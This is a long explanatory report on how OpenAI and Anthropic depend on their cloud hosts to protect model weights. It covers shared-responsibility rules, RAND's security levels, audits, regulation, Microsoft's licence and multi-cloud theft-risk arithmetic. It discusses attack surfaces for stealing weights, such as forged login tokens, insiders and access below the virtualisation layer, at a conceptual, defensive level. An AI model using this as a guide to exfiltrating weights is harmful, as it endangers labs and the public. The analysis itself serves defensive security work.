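# How OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the security of Microsoft, Amazon and Google

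## How protection is divided between an AI lab and its cloud provider

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, build some of the world's most capable AI models, mostly on other companies' computers. Many of those computers belong to Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud, the largest cloud providers, which rent out computers, storage and the software that manages them. An AI lab here means a developer of leading models that owns no large public cloud. Such a lab cannot guard its models alone, because the provider hires the guards at the data centre, writes the software that separates customers from one another and runs the system that checks who is logging in.

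A model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, need the most protection. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without the lab. The lab can cut off a customer who abuses its service, but it cannot take back a stolen copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a thief would want the weights above all else. Reproducing a model from scratch takes data, research and an enormous amount of computing, with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy takes some computers, at an estimated cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights.

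By early 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing cases at Meta and the French firm Mistral. In both, the leaked copy was apparently one the developer had shared with an outsider. Neither leak involved a break-in at a cloud provider.

AI labs rent computing power from cloud providers because training a large model takes so much of it. RAND cited an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing). Finishing that in months requires running a great many chips at once, in buildings with enough power and cooling for them. The cloud providers already had such buildings, knew how to build more, and were willing to invest in the labs that would use them.

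### Where the line runs

Under a rule called shared responsibility, the cloud provider secures the underlying cloud and the customer secures what it puts there. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each publish a version of this rule.

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. Amazon secures everything from the virtualisation layer, the software that splits one physical machine among several customers, down to the buildings. A customer who rents a plain virtual machine must patch its operating system and configure its firewall. A customer who uses Amazon's storage service, S3, leaves the operating system to Amazon but still chooses the encryption options and grants permissions. AWS lists only physical controls as fully inherited, meaning that the customer benefits from them without building anything.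 The same idea extends to a provider's hardware, software and staff, and all of this can be called "inherited protection".

Microsoft instead starts by listing what the customer is responsible for whatever it rents: data, endpoints (the devices people work on), accounts and access management. Of the three companies, only Microsoft adds a passage on AI to its general guidance. Under it, Microsoft secures the AI infrastructure, the hosting of models and the safeguards built into the platform, while the customer protects its own data and defends against malicious prompts. This division suits a bank buying access to a model, but it is an awkward fit for OpenAI because the model on Microsoft's machines is OpenAI's own.

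Google Cloud, like AWS, gives the customer most of the security work on rented machines, but it is more open about the weaknesses of this "shared responsibility" model. Google argues that the model "stops short" of giving customers better security. It offers an approach it calls "shared fate", which includes ready-made secure configurations and access to cyber insurance through Munich Re and Allianz. Google also concedes that the two sides' duties in handling an incident "aren't easily defined". This is a serious gap for a lab that suspects a theft, because the evidence may be in systems that only the provider can search.

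The three providers' documents differ mostly in emphasis. On rented machines, all three providers are responsible for securing the buildings, the hardware and the virtualisation layer, and leave data and access policies to the customer. None of the documents mentions model weights, which fall under customer data, as a payroll file would.

Responsibility is hard to divide for identity services, which determine who is logged in and what they can access, because the provider and the customer each control part of them. Microsoft's *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing* (2017) used identity as an example of a shared duty, in which the customer decides whether to require a second proof of identity at login and Microsoft is responsible for the login system working properly. A customer can get every setting right and still be exposed if an intruder obtains the provider's signing key, the secret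 used to mark login tokens as genuine, because the intruder can then forge tokens. This is a provider-side failure, meaning a breach that is caused by the provider's own systems or staff and that the customer cannot prevent. A customer-side failure comes from the customer's own settings, passwords or staff.

### One weights file, layer by layer

When a lab trains a model on rented machines, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of chips, and the lab's software regularly saves a copy so that a crash does not erase weeks of work. A copy saved late in training is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. The lab keeps the finished model encrypted in the provider's storage. To serve it to the public, the lab copies the file to many machines, possibly in several countries, and each machine decrypts it into memory to run it. The weights are most exposed while in use, because chips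 ordinarily compute on unencrypted numbers. Confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data in memory encrypted against the machine's own operator, is meant to reduce this exposure.

| Layer | When the file depends on it | Who secures it | What the lab can do about a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Training, storage, serving | Provider | Never see it, unless the provider reports it. Encryption limits the value of a stolen disk |
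| Hardware | Training, storage, serving | Provider and its suppliers | Never see it, in most cases: tampering can sit below anything the lab can inspect |
| Virtualisation software | Training and serving | Provider | Rarely see it: the traces are in the provider's logs |
| Identity service | Every login and every request for the file | Provider runs it; lab sets the login rules | Detect forged logins at best, if the provider supplies the right logs and the lab reads them |
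| Encryption keys | Storage, and each loading into memory | Lab decides who may use them; provider secures the key service, unless the lab holds the keys elsewhere | Prevent misuse by its own people; detect odd requests; never see a theft from inside the provider's key service |
| The lab's accounts | Training, storage, serving | Lab | Prevent it |
| The lab's staff | Training, storage, serving | Lab | Prevent some of it, by letting few people read the weights; detect some of the rest |

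A lab can change this division slightly. If it rents whole machines, it no longer shares them with other customers, though the provider's management software remains on them. If it holds its encryption keys outside the provider's key service, it becomes responsible for protecting the keys to stored copies, but it still has to release the key whenever the model runs.

The large size of model weights helps the defender somewhat. RAND assumed that files of several terabytes are easier to monitor and harder to copy unnoticed than small ones. But a lab monitors the data leaving its own systems, and someone who copies the weights from beneath the virtualisation layer can send them out over the provider's network, which the lab can't see.

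Most thefts would not necessarily begin in the upper rows of the table. Google Cloud attributes most cloud breaches to misconfiguration, which is usually the customer's doing. A cloud company has an interest in that finding, which describes ordinary customers rather than AI labs, but the experts RAND interviewed also ranked insiders high among their worries. The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April of that year through a contractor's access. They were able to use the model, which is different from taking its weights, and they got in through access that was the lab's responsibility to protect.

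### Landlord, seller and licensee

The table is based on the assumption that the provider only owns the computers and rents them out, while the lab controls everything that runs on them. Under that arrangement, the provider's employees have no business reason to read the weights, so any attempt to do so is suspicious.

A provider can also sell the lab's models to its own customers through a model-hosting service, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry. The provider then takes on some of the responsibility for protecting the model weights. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, Amazon copies a delivered model into accounts that it runs and that the model's developer cannot enter. This protects Bedrock's customers by keeping their prompts from the developer, but it also means that the lab relies on Amazon to secure the accounts holding that copy of the weights, which the lab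 could otherwise do itself.

A licensee has a right to the technology itself. Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, in September 2020. Such a licence may allow the provider's own engineers to hold and study the model, in which case security depends less on keeping them out than on how well the provider guards its copies. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights includes taking extra copies kept under weaker protection and going through vendors who have access to sensitive information.

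One company can fill all of these roles for the same lab, and a safeguard in one role may give no protection in another. For example, strict limits on a cloud provider's technicians do little to protect a copy of the lab's model that the same company's product team is entitled to run.

### Whether to inherit protection

Microsoft makes the usual case for moving to a cloud in its shared-responsibility guidance. It argues that an organisation running its own data centre has limited money and staff for security, so some work is left undone and attackers find openings at every layer. In its view, handing routine work to the provider frees the organisation's staff for the rest and lets it benefit from what the provider learns from attacks on others. Microsoft reported in its *Digital Defense Report* for 2025 that it processes more than 100 trillion security signals a day. That number reflects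 how much Microsoft can observe more than how skilled it is at security, but no lab sees a comparable volume.

At a White House meeting in August 2021, Microsoft pledged to spend $20 billion on security over five years and Google pledged $10 billion, while Amazon offered free training and login devices without naming a total. Both sums also covered products or public projects, so they don't show how much the companies spend on protecting their clouds. Microsoft later assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its security reforms. The labs have published much less about their security resources. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic expected its next security standard to require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. OpenAI appears to have published neither a security budget nor the share of its employees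 who work on security.

Microsoft wrote its argument with ordinary companies in mind, and it is weaker for a lab that can raise tens of billions of dollars. Such a lab would still be short of time and experience. To build its own cloud, it would have to write or buy a virtualisation layer, an identity service and a key store, and it would be running new, less-tested versions of all three while being a target for the world's best-funded hackers.

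One argument against relying on a cloud provider is that hackers have far more reason to look for flaws in its common software than in one company's systems, because a single flaw can expose many tenants. RAND notes that states invest heavily in finding weaknesses in widely used software because they can reuse them in one operation after another at little extra cost. A lab on a large cloud may therefore be exposed to an attack that somebody developed to use against a government ministry. Another argument is that the lab can see little of what happens in the layers the provider runs. It cannot patch them or search their logs, and it may hear of a breach late.

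Renting from Microsoft, Amazon or Google almost certainly makes a lab more secure against ordinary criminals. The benefit is much less clear against a capable state, because the provider is itself a valuable target to states.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that the field commonly uses. Each level is defined by the attacker that a system should be able to stop, and has a benchmark set of security measures. The cloud provider is wholly or partly responsible for several of these measures.

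| Level | Attacker it should stop | Measures that involve the provider |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Use of a cloud provider's data centres |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Guarded buildings; a review of suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Regular sweeps for unauthorised devices; suppliers as secure as the lab itself |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing; compliance with FedRAMP High; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
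| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; protection equal to that for top-secret compartmented intelligence |

A reputable cloud provider supplies the physical security for RAND's lowest security level largely automatically. RAND advised organisations at that level to rely on existing products, because products they built themselves were more likely to add weaknesses than remove them. At higher levels, the protection a lab inherits from its provider is not enough, and RAND thought that SL4 might require data centres themselves to be set up differently. SL3 is ambiguous about who counts as an insider, meaning someone whose job gives them access to the systems concerned. RAND gave company employees as its example, and it is still disputed whether the provider's engineers also count.

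RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Outside estimates since then put the labs well short of it. The head of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit working towards the top level, guessed in a talk titled *Security* that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed them at roughly SL3 in 2026. Both estimates are informed opinions that don't rest on a published inspection or grade the provider's layers separately.

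*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the task force, has since set out what the top level might require. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. The goal is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The weights would be kept in enclaves on a network with no outside connection, each enclave in a single building, with physical limits on bandwidth so that no one could move them out quickly. The chips would have to protect the model even when an intruder controls the host machine, and the draft lists several ways current commercial chips fall short.

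Little of this resembles renting space in a public cloud. Anyone entering the protected area unescorted would need the highest of five grades of vetting, presumably including a provider's repair technicians. The draft's provisional list of contributors includes OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but nobody listed as then working for Microsoft, AWS or Google Cloud. The list is unfinished and includes only people who agreed to be named, so employees of those companies may also have contributed. A lab that wanted SL5 in a rented building would need the owner to agree years in advance, because the construction and the chips take that long.

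Two other publications include a role for governments. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach the top level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels from weights to the research ideas behind them and finds that the upper two might need government support. Ideas are harder to contain than weights because people also remember and discuss them, and better protection from a cloud provider would do little to stop ideas from leaking that way.

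### What an audit report covers

A lab that cannot inspect the layers its provider runs relies mainly on inspections by others. AWS tells customers to use its compliance documents to evaluate its controls, and Google Cloud lets customers present the controls they inherit from it as evidence to their own auditors.

The most common such document is a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the provider had suitable controls on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether those controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. FedRAMP is the US government's scheme for approving cloud services for federal use. An assessor tests the service against a catalogue of government controls, about four hundred of them at the High level, and the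 provider must keep reporting afterwards.

These checks are useful. They catch a provider that never removes former employees' access or never tests its backups. They also have limits that matter for weights:

- The auditor examines the services within an agreed boundary, and a new service stays outside it until somebody assesses it.
- A SOC 2 auditor works largely from samples of evidence about past months. A control can pass on that basis and still fail against a patient intruder.
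- The provider's report assumes that customers do their own part, and the auditor does not check whether a particular lab has.

Exchange Online, the Microsoft email service that intruders entered in 2023 with forged login tokens, had FedRAMP authorisation at the time.

RAND's SL4 benchmark includes FedRAMP High as one item among dozens. It also includes repeated staged attempts, both automated and manual, to steal the weights. A lab can stage these against its own accounts whenever it likes, but it would ordinarily need the provider's consent to stage them against the provider's virtualisation layer or identity service. A customer as large as OpenAI or Anthropic may be able to negotiate for that consent, or for more detailed logs, but such terms seldom become public.

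### Where the law puts the duty

European and Californian law both make the developer responsible for security. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (2024), providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure". A lab that rents this infrastructure is still responsible for it, and has to secure buildings it does not control through its contract with the cloud provider. Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way of showing compliance, state which attackers, including insiders, they intend to withstand, and adopt measures such as encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit.

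California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, works mainly through disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A cloud company has these duties only for models it develops itself, not for models it hosts for others.

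The outside audits that AI companies agreed with the White House in 2026 follow the same pattern. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is part of SpaceX, signed the September accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Each signatory promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to read the results. The text, which is under 400 words long by AFP's count in *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), asks for controls in areas that include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but the pledge is voluntary and sets no date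 for finishing an audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The accord therefore does not directly cover Azure or AWS. Google did sign, and its auditor could in principle examine how Google Cloud handles Anthropic's models, but the published commitments concern each company's own controls and do not mention hosting. OpenAI's auditor can examine how OpenAI has set its permissions on Azure. The auditor would need Microsoft's cooperation to test anything beneath those permissions, and without it would probably just read Microsoft's SOC 2 report.

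## OpenAI: from Microsoft alone to several clouds

For about five years, Microsoft was the only cloud provider whose cooperation OpenAI needed. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI moved its work onto Azure. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) dates the exclusive arrangement from that investment, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) dates it from 2023. The earlier date is probably right, because the companies described their computing partnership as exclusive when they announced it in July 2019.

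Oracle began supplying extra capacity in 2024, but as an extension of Azure. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity but kept a right of first refusal, which let it supply any new capacity before OpenAI went to a rival. OpenAI then signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion during 2025 with CoreWeave, a company that mainly rents out Nvidia chips. OpenAI made its first deal with Google's cloud in the summer of 2025, according to Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. The largest new contract was with Oracle, worth $300 billion over five years according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s models are now available everywhere*. It covers computing for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme.

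Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement with OpenAI on 28 October in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. Six days later, OpenAI (2025) announced a $38 billion contract with AWS. In February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI extended that contract by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI agreed to use about two gigawatts of computing on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

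Until then, outside developers building OpenAI's models into their own software generally had to use Azure. Foley recounts that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action. Microsoft and OpenAI settled the matter on 27 April 2026 by amending their agreement. The terms OpenAI (2026) published allow it to sell all its products through any cloud. New products still go to Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support the capabilities they need and chooses not to.

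OpenAI's models appeared on Amazon Bedrock the next day in a limited preview. AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) announced their full release on 1 June. Amazon added GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, on 8 September (Amazon, 2026). On 1 December, OpenAI opened GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work, to eligible AWS customers (OpenAI, 2026).

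OpenAI announced in October that its models were also coming to Google Cloud's model-hosting service. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) described the first stage as an invitation-only test that customers could not use for live products.

OpenAI has also contracted with smaller companies. In August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt data-centre campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). In November it contracted for 457 megawatts of capacity on AMD chips from TensorWave for six years, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) put OpenAI's signed computing contracts that month at $730.4 billion, counting optional amounts at their maximum.

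### Microsoft's licence

OpenAI now rents computers from other companies as well as Microsoft, but Microsoft still has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, regardless of whose computers OpenAI uses.

The October 2025 agreement contains the clearest public wording on Microsoft's rights relating to OpenAI's model weights. The companies separated OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind its models, from its other intellectual property, which includes model architecture, model weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models. They added that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) had described its rights more loosely as "inclusive of model and infrastructure". The IPKat (2026), an intellectual-property blog, also takes the October wording to mean that Microsoft has rights relating to the weights.

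The companies classed models meant only for internal use or research as research, and gave Microsoft rights to research until 2030 or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who keeps public notes on the industry, found the distinction unclear as published. On a plain reading, Microsoft had some right even to unreleased models, which are often the ones a lab most wants to protect. The April 2026 announcement made the licence non-exclusive but did not mention weights or research, so outsiders cannot tell whether the October division still applies.

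Microsoft has the right to use OpenAI's weights, and it almost certainly runs some copies itself. In its documentation for the Azure service that sells OpenAI's models, Microsoft has stated that it hosts them in its own environment, separately from the services that OpenAI operates, which it could not do without the weights on its machines. The published terms do not specify how many copies Microsoft may keep, where it may keep them or which of its employees may open them.

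Microsoft's engineers may also work on the weights directly. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described building technology from the GPT models into the core of Office and said he planned "mid-training runs on top of a GPT family" using Microsoft's own data. Mid-training further adjusts a model's weights, so the machines doing it must hold them. Nadella did not specify who would control those machines, and Microsoft could in principle train a model in an environment that stops its engineers from copying the weights. In earlier remarks quoted by Windows Central, he claimed that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability" to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. He was reassuring customers and had reason to put it strongly, but the claim is easier to believe if Microsoft has access to the weights.

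For security, the important difference is who controls access. OpenAI can decide which of its own employees may read a file in its Azure tenant, but it may have no control over who reads a copy that Microsoft holds under licence, or a new version that a Microsoft product team makes by training the model further. A version trained to work on spreadsheets would keep most of the original's abilities, so a thief would want it for the same reasons. Microsoft's rights also cover the architecture and the code for running the models, and a thief who stole these too would not have to infer them.

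Microsoft's security outside its cloud business therefore matters to OpenAI too, including how it protects email, source code and employees' accounts. Chinese and Russian state hackers got into Microsoft's systems in separate intrusions that began in 2023. There is no public evidence that either group reached OpenAI's weights. Even if OpenAI left Azure altogether, it would still depend on Microsoft to protect any copies of the weights that Microsoft holds under the licence.

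Amazon's access to OpenAI's model weights is less clear. Under the February 2026 deal, Amazon's teams can tailor OpenAI's models for Amazon's own products. They could do this through a service that doesn't give them access to the weights, and Amazon's announcement does not indicate that it received a licence like Microsoft's.

### What OpenAI does itself

OpenAI described its own protections in most detail in a June 2024 post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. At the time, its research systems ran on Azure. More than one person had to approve access to storage that held sensitive model weights. Private connections kept that storage off the open internet, and network controls let data leave the research environment only for approved destinations. OpenAI also had outsiders try to break in.

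These are sensible measures against a dishonest employee or a stolen password. But they depended partly on Microsoft, because OpenAI's employees logged in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Requiring a second approver protects much less if an intruder can forge both people's logins. OpenAI appears not to have published a comparable account of how it protects weights on Oracle, AWS or Google Cloud.

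In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which is its policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI committed to stronger security controls for any model that reaches a "High" level of capability in areas such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has worked out what safeguards and security controls that level needs. The framework's list of possible controls includes data-centre security, isolation of workloads, encryption and independent audits, several of which depend wholly or partly on the cloud host. The framework does not tie "High" to one of RAND's security levels, so it is difficult to judge which attackers OpenAI expects its controls to stop.

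The system cards OpenAI publishes with its models add little on this point. OpenAI treated the main reasoning model in GPT-5, released in August 2025, as "High" for biological and chemical risk. In that model's system card, it listed access controls, infrastructure security, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and a programme for detecting insider threats. It did not explain how those measures worked on each host, or whether they covered copies that Microsoft ran.

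OpenAI was more direct about hosts in *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published in May 2024. The paper argued that the separation between tenants should hold even when the weakness lies with the infrastructure provider, and called for encrypted AI chips and data centres with strict rules on carrying storage devices in or out. These were proposals to the industry, and OpenAI did not claim that Azure already met them. In March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was working with its Stargate partners on hardware-backed security and on systems that check every request instead of trusting anything already inside the network. This suggests that OpenAI negotiates over security with its hosts, but it has not published what they agreed to.

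### Are several clouds safer than one?

Because OpenAI has several hosts, it could keep some of its services running if Azure failed for a week or if it fell out with Microsoft. It also matters less if one host runs short of money. Oracle had raised $20 billion by November 2026 and insisted that its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). This protection depends on the other hosts' spare capacity, which may be small. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said in April 2026 that OpenAI would "gladly take more capacity" than AWS could then provide, The Next Web reported.

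Using more hosts makes a complete outage of OpenAI's service less likely, because every host would have to fail, but it raises the risk of theft, because a thief needs to succeed at only one host that holds the model weights.

Suppose, for illustration, that each host holds a copy and has a 2 per cent chance each year of having it stolen, independently of the others. With four hosts, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for one host. Over five years, the risk is about 33 per cent with four hosts and 10 per cent with one. If 2 per cent were instead each host's yearly chance of a long breakdown, all four would break down in the same year only about once in six million years.

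Constellation Research listed Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle and AWS as OpenAI's hosts in November 2025. Adding CoreWeave and TensorWave raises the count from four to six, though the companies differ in what they are known to do with OpenAI's models.

| Company | Role | What is public about OpenAI's models there |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Host, seller and licensee | Rights that covered weights under the October 2025 terms; new products arrive here first |
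| Amazon | Host and seller | GPT-6 Astra and specialised security models on Bedrock |
| Google | Host; seller in preview | GPT-6 Astra offered to invited testers in October 2026 |
| Oracle | Host | A $300 billion contract, but no list of models |
| CoreWeave | Host | Contracts worth up to $22.4 billion, but no list of models |
| TensorWave | Host under a 2026 contract | 457 megawatts of capacity, but no list of models |

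The hosts' risks are unlikely to be fully independent, because many of the hosts use the same Nvidia chips. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI inks $38B AI infrastructure deal with AWS* (2025) reports that the first AWS contract was for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. If every theft came from a flaw that exposed all four hosts at once, the yearly risk would be 2 per cent again. If no two thefts ever fell in the same year, it would be 8 per cent. Any other pattern gives a figure in between, so shared flaws make the simple calculation too pessimistic.

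OpenAI's own staff and software are also common to all the hosts. A thief who took over a senior administrator's account might reach copies of the weights on several clouds, but could have stolen them from just one, so adding hosts does not multiply that risk.

Using several clouds could also raise the risk, though. Each cloud has its own identity service, permissions and key store, and OpenAI's security team has to configure all of them correctly. OpenAI also has to move the weights between clouds. A team that knew Azure well in 2024 now has several unfamiliar systems to defend, and is more likely to misconfigure one of them. On the other hand, a hacking group with limited staff may have to choose one target, which would lower the chance of an attack on each of the others.

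Assuming that all hosts are equally risky is even less realistic. If three hosts each had a yearly risk of 1 per cent and a fourth had a risk of 5 per cent, the total would again be about 7.8 per cent, but dropping the fourth host would cut it to about 3 per cent. A patient attacker would look for the weakest host, so the average security of OpenAI's hosts matters less than the security of the worst one that holds valuable weights. Smaller providers are not necessarily less secure, and a company with fewer services has fewer places where flaws can occur. But they have less experience of defending against states, and outsiders have less of a record by which to judge them.

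OpenAI may also depend on more companies than it has contracts with. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies, and Nadella told the Dwarkesh Podcast that it would lease buildings and even rent chips as a service if it ran short of capacity. He did not mention running OpenAI's models on those machines. If Microsoft did, the security of weights nominally on Azure might depend on another company's guards and technicians.

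Microsoft keeps its licence rights through 2032, so OpenAI cannot simply replace it with a single safer host. If OpenAI moved everything to one new host and Microsoft kept its own copies, two companies would hold weights, and the yearly risk under the original assumptions would be about 4 per cent. Each further host adds to the risk from Microsoft, which OpenAI cannot easily remove.

The best security argument for using several hosts is that OpenAI can threaten to move its business. OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders in early 2026, according to Foley. That gives it some leverage in negotiations over security, whereas before 2025 it had no other host to turn to if Microsoft refused. But OpenAI's large spending commitments weaken the threat, and AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of its contracts. No public evidence shows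 that OpenAI has used its position to win better security.

OpenAI could get most of the benefit of several hosts with less of the added risk by training its best models with one or two hosts and giving the others only older or smaller models, whose theft would matter less. It may do this for models it has not released. For the models it sells, it has a commercial reason to put the newest ones on several clouds, because customers want them on the cloud they already use. By October 2026 GPT-6 Astra was on sale through Amazon and in testing at Google.

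## Anthropic: Claude on the computers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic spread its work across rival clouds earlier than OpenAI did. It was already a Google Cloud customer when it named Amazon its main provider in September 2023. In November 2025 it added Microsoft and promised to buy $30 billion of computing on Azure. It began signing contracts with SpaceX in May 2026.

Anthropic disclosed many of the terms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026) extracted the end dates and exit terms shown below in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Anthropic amended the filing a week later, and its minimum payment to Google rose from about $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the higher figure.

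| Host | Commitment | Ends | How Anthropic can leave early | Its own interest in AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right | Develops Gemini; sells Claude; owns Anthropic shares |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a similar breach by Amazon | Develops Nova; sells Claude; owns Anthropic shares |
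| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a similar breach, though Anthropic can cancel capacity that never arrives | Licensed to use OpenAI's models; sells Claude; owns Anthropic shares |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | Develops Grok |

Anthropic must pay the minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the machines. Its total commitments are larger, and the published figures differ because they count different things. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) put the company's cloud contracts at $475 billion or more, including deals with the smaller companies Nscale and Lambda, and the total with leased chips at up to $750 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the amended filing gave $895.4 billion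 for all computing.

Much of the computing runs on chips that the hosts designed. InterCapital, an investment firm, reports that Amazon agreed in April 2026 to provide up to 5 gigawatts of its Trainium chips. In the same month, Anthropic arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPU chips through Broadcom, which helps Google design them. Broadcom also leases equipment to Anthropic and lends it money for the rent. Although Broadcom isn't a cloud provider, it supplies hardware at a lower level than Anthropic can inspect.

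SpaceX's part grew fastest. Its data centres include Colossus, the Memphis complex that Musk's AI company xAI built to train Grok. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that SpaceX's prospectus recorded a contract worth $1.25 billion a month for two clusters of data centres. By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had signed further deals that would bring the monthly bill to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December.

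To use all this capacity, Anthropic wrote software that assigns each job to a cloud and a type of chip. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the software took years to build and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. It is probably also an attractive target for attackers, because it needs some form of access to every cloud to start jobs there.

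### Hosts that are also shareholders and rivals

Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are "multifaceted and complex". The three companies supply its computers, compete with it, own part of it and buy its models. Forlini quotes two of the resulting risks, that the companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" when chips are short and that they might "gain insight" into Anthropic's business that would help them compete.

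Neither warning is about stealing weights. Without breaking into anything, a host knows how many chips a customer rents, how much power they draw and when a long training run begins. Google could use those facts to estimate when a new Claude model will arrive, but not to run the model.

News coverage of the prospectus has focused more on money than on theft. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists cyber threats among the China-related risks that Anthropic disclosed, alongside export controls and limits on where it can sell. Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a mention of theft is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks theft is.

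Owning shares does not give a host the right to read the weights. Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold a class of stock that carries no votes except where the law requires them. Amazon's stake is capped at 12 per cent and Google's at 14.99 per cent, though each investor can waive its own cap. The published terms contain nothing like Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology.

The investments give the hosts a financial reason to protect Claude. Fortune (2026) put Google's stake at roughly 14 per cent in June, when Anthropic's latest valuation was $965 billion. On those figures the stake was worth about $135 billion, and Google also expects at least $121.3 billion in payments. Google's management has good reason not to order a theft, because it would be risking both. But this would do little to deter a bribed technician, or a foreign agency that has broken into a technician's account.

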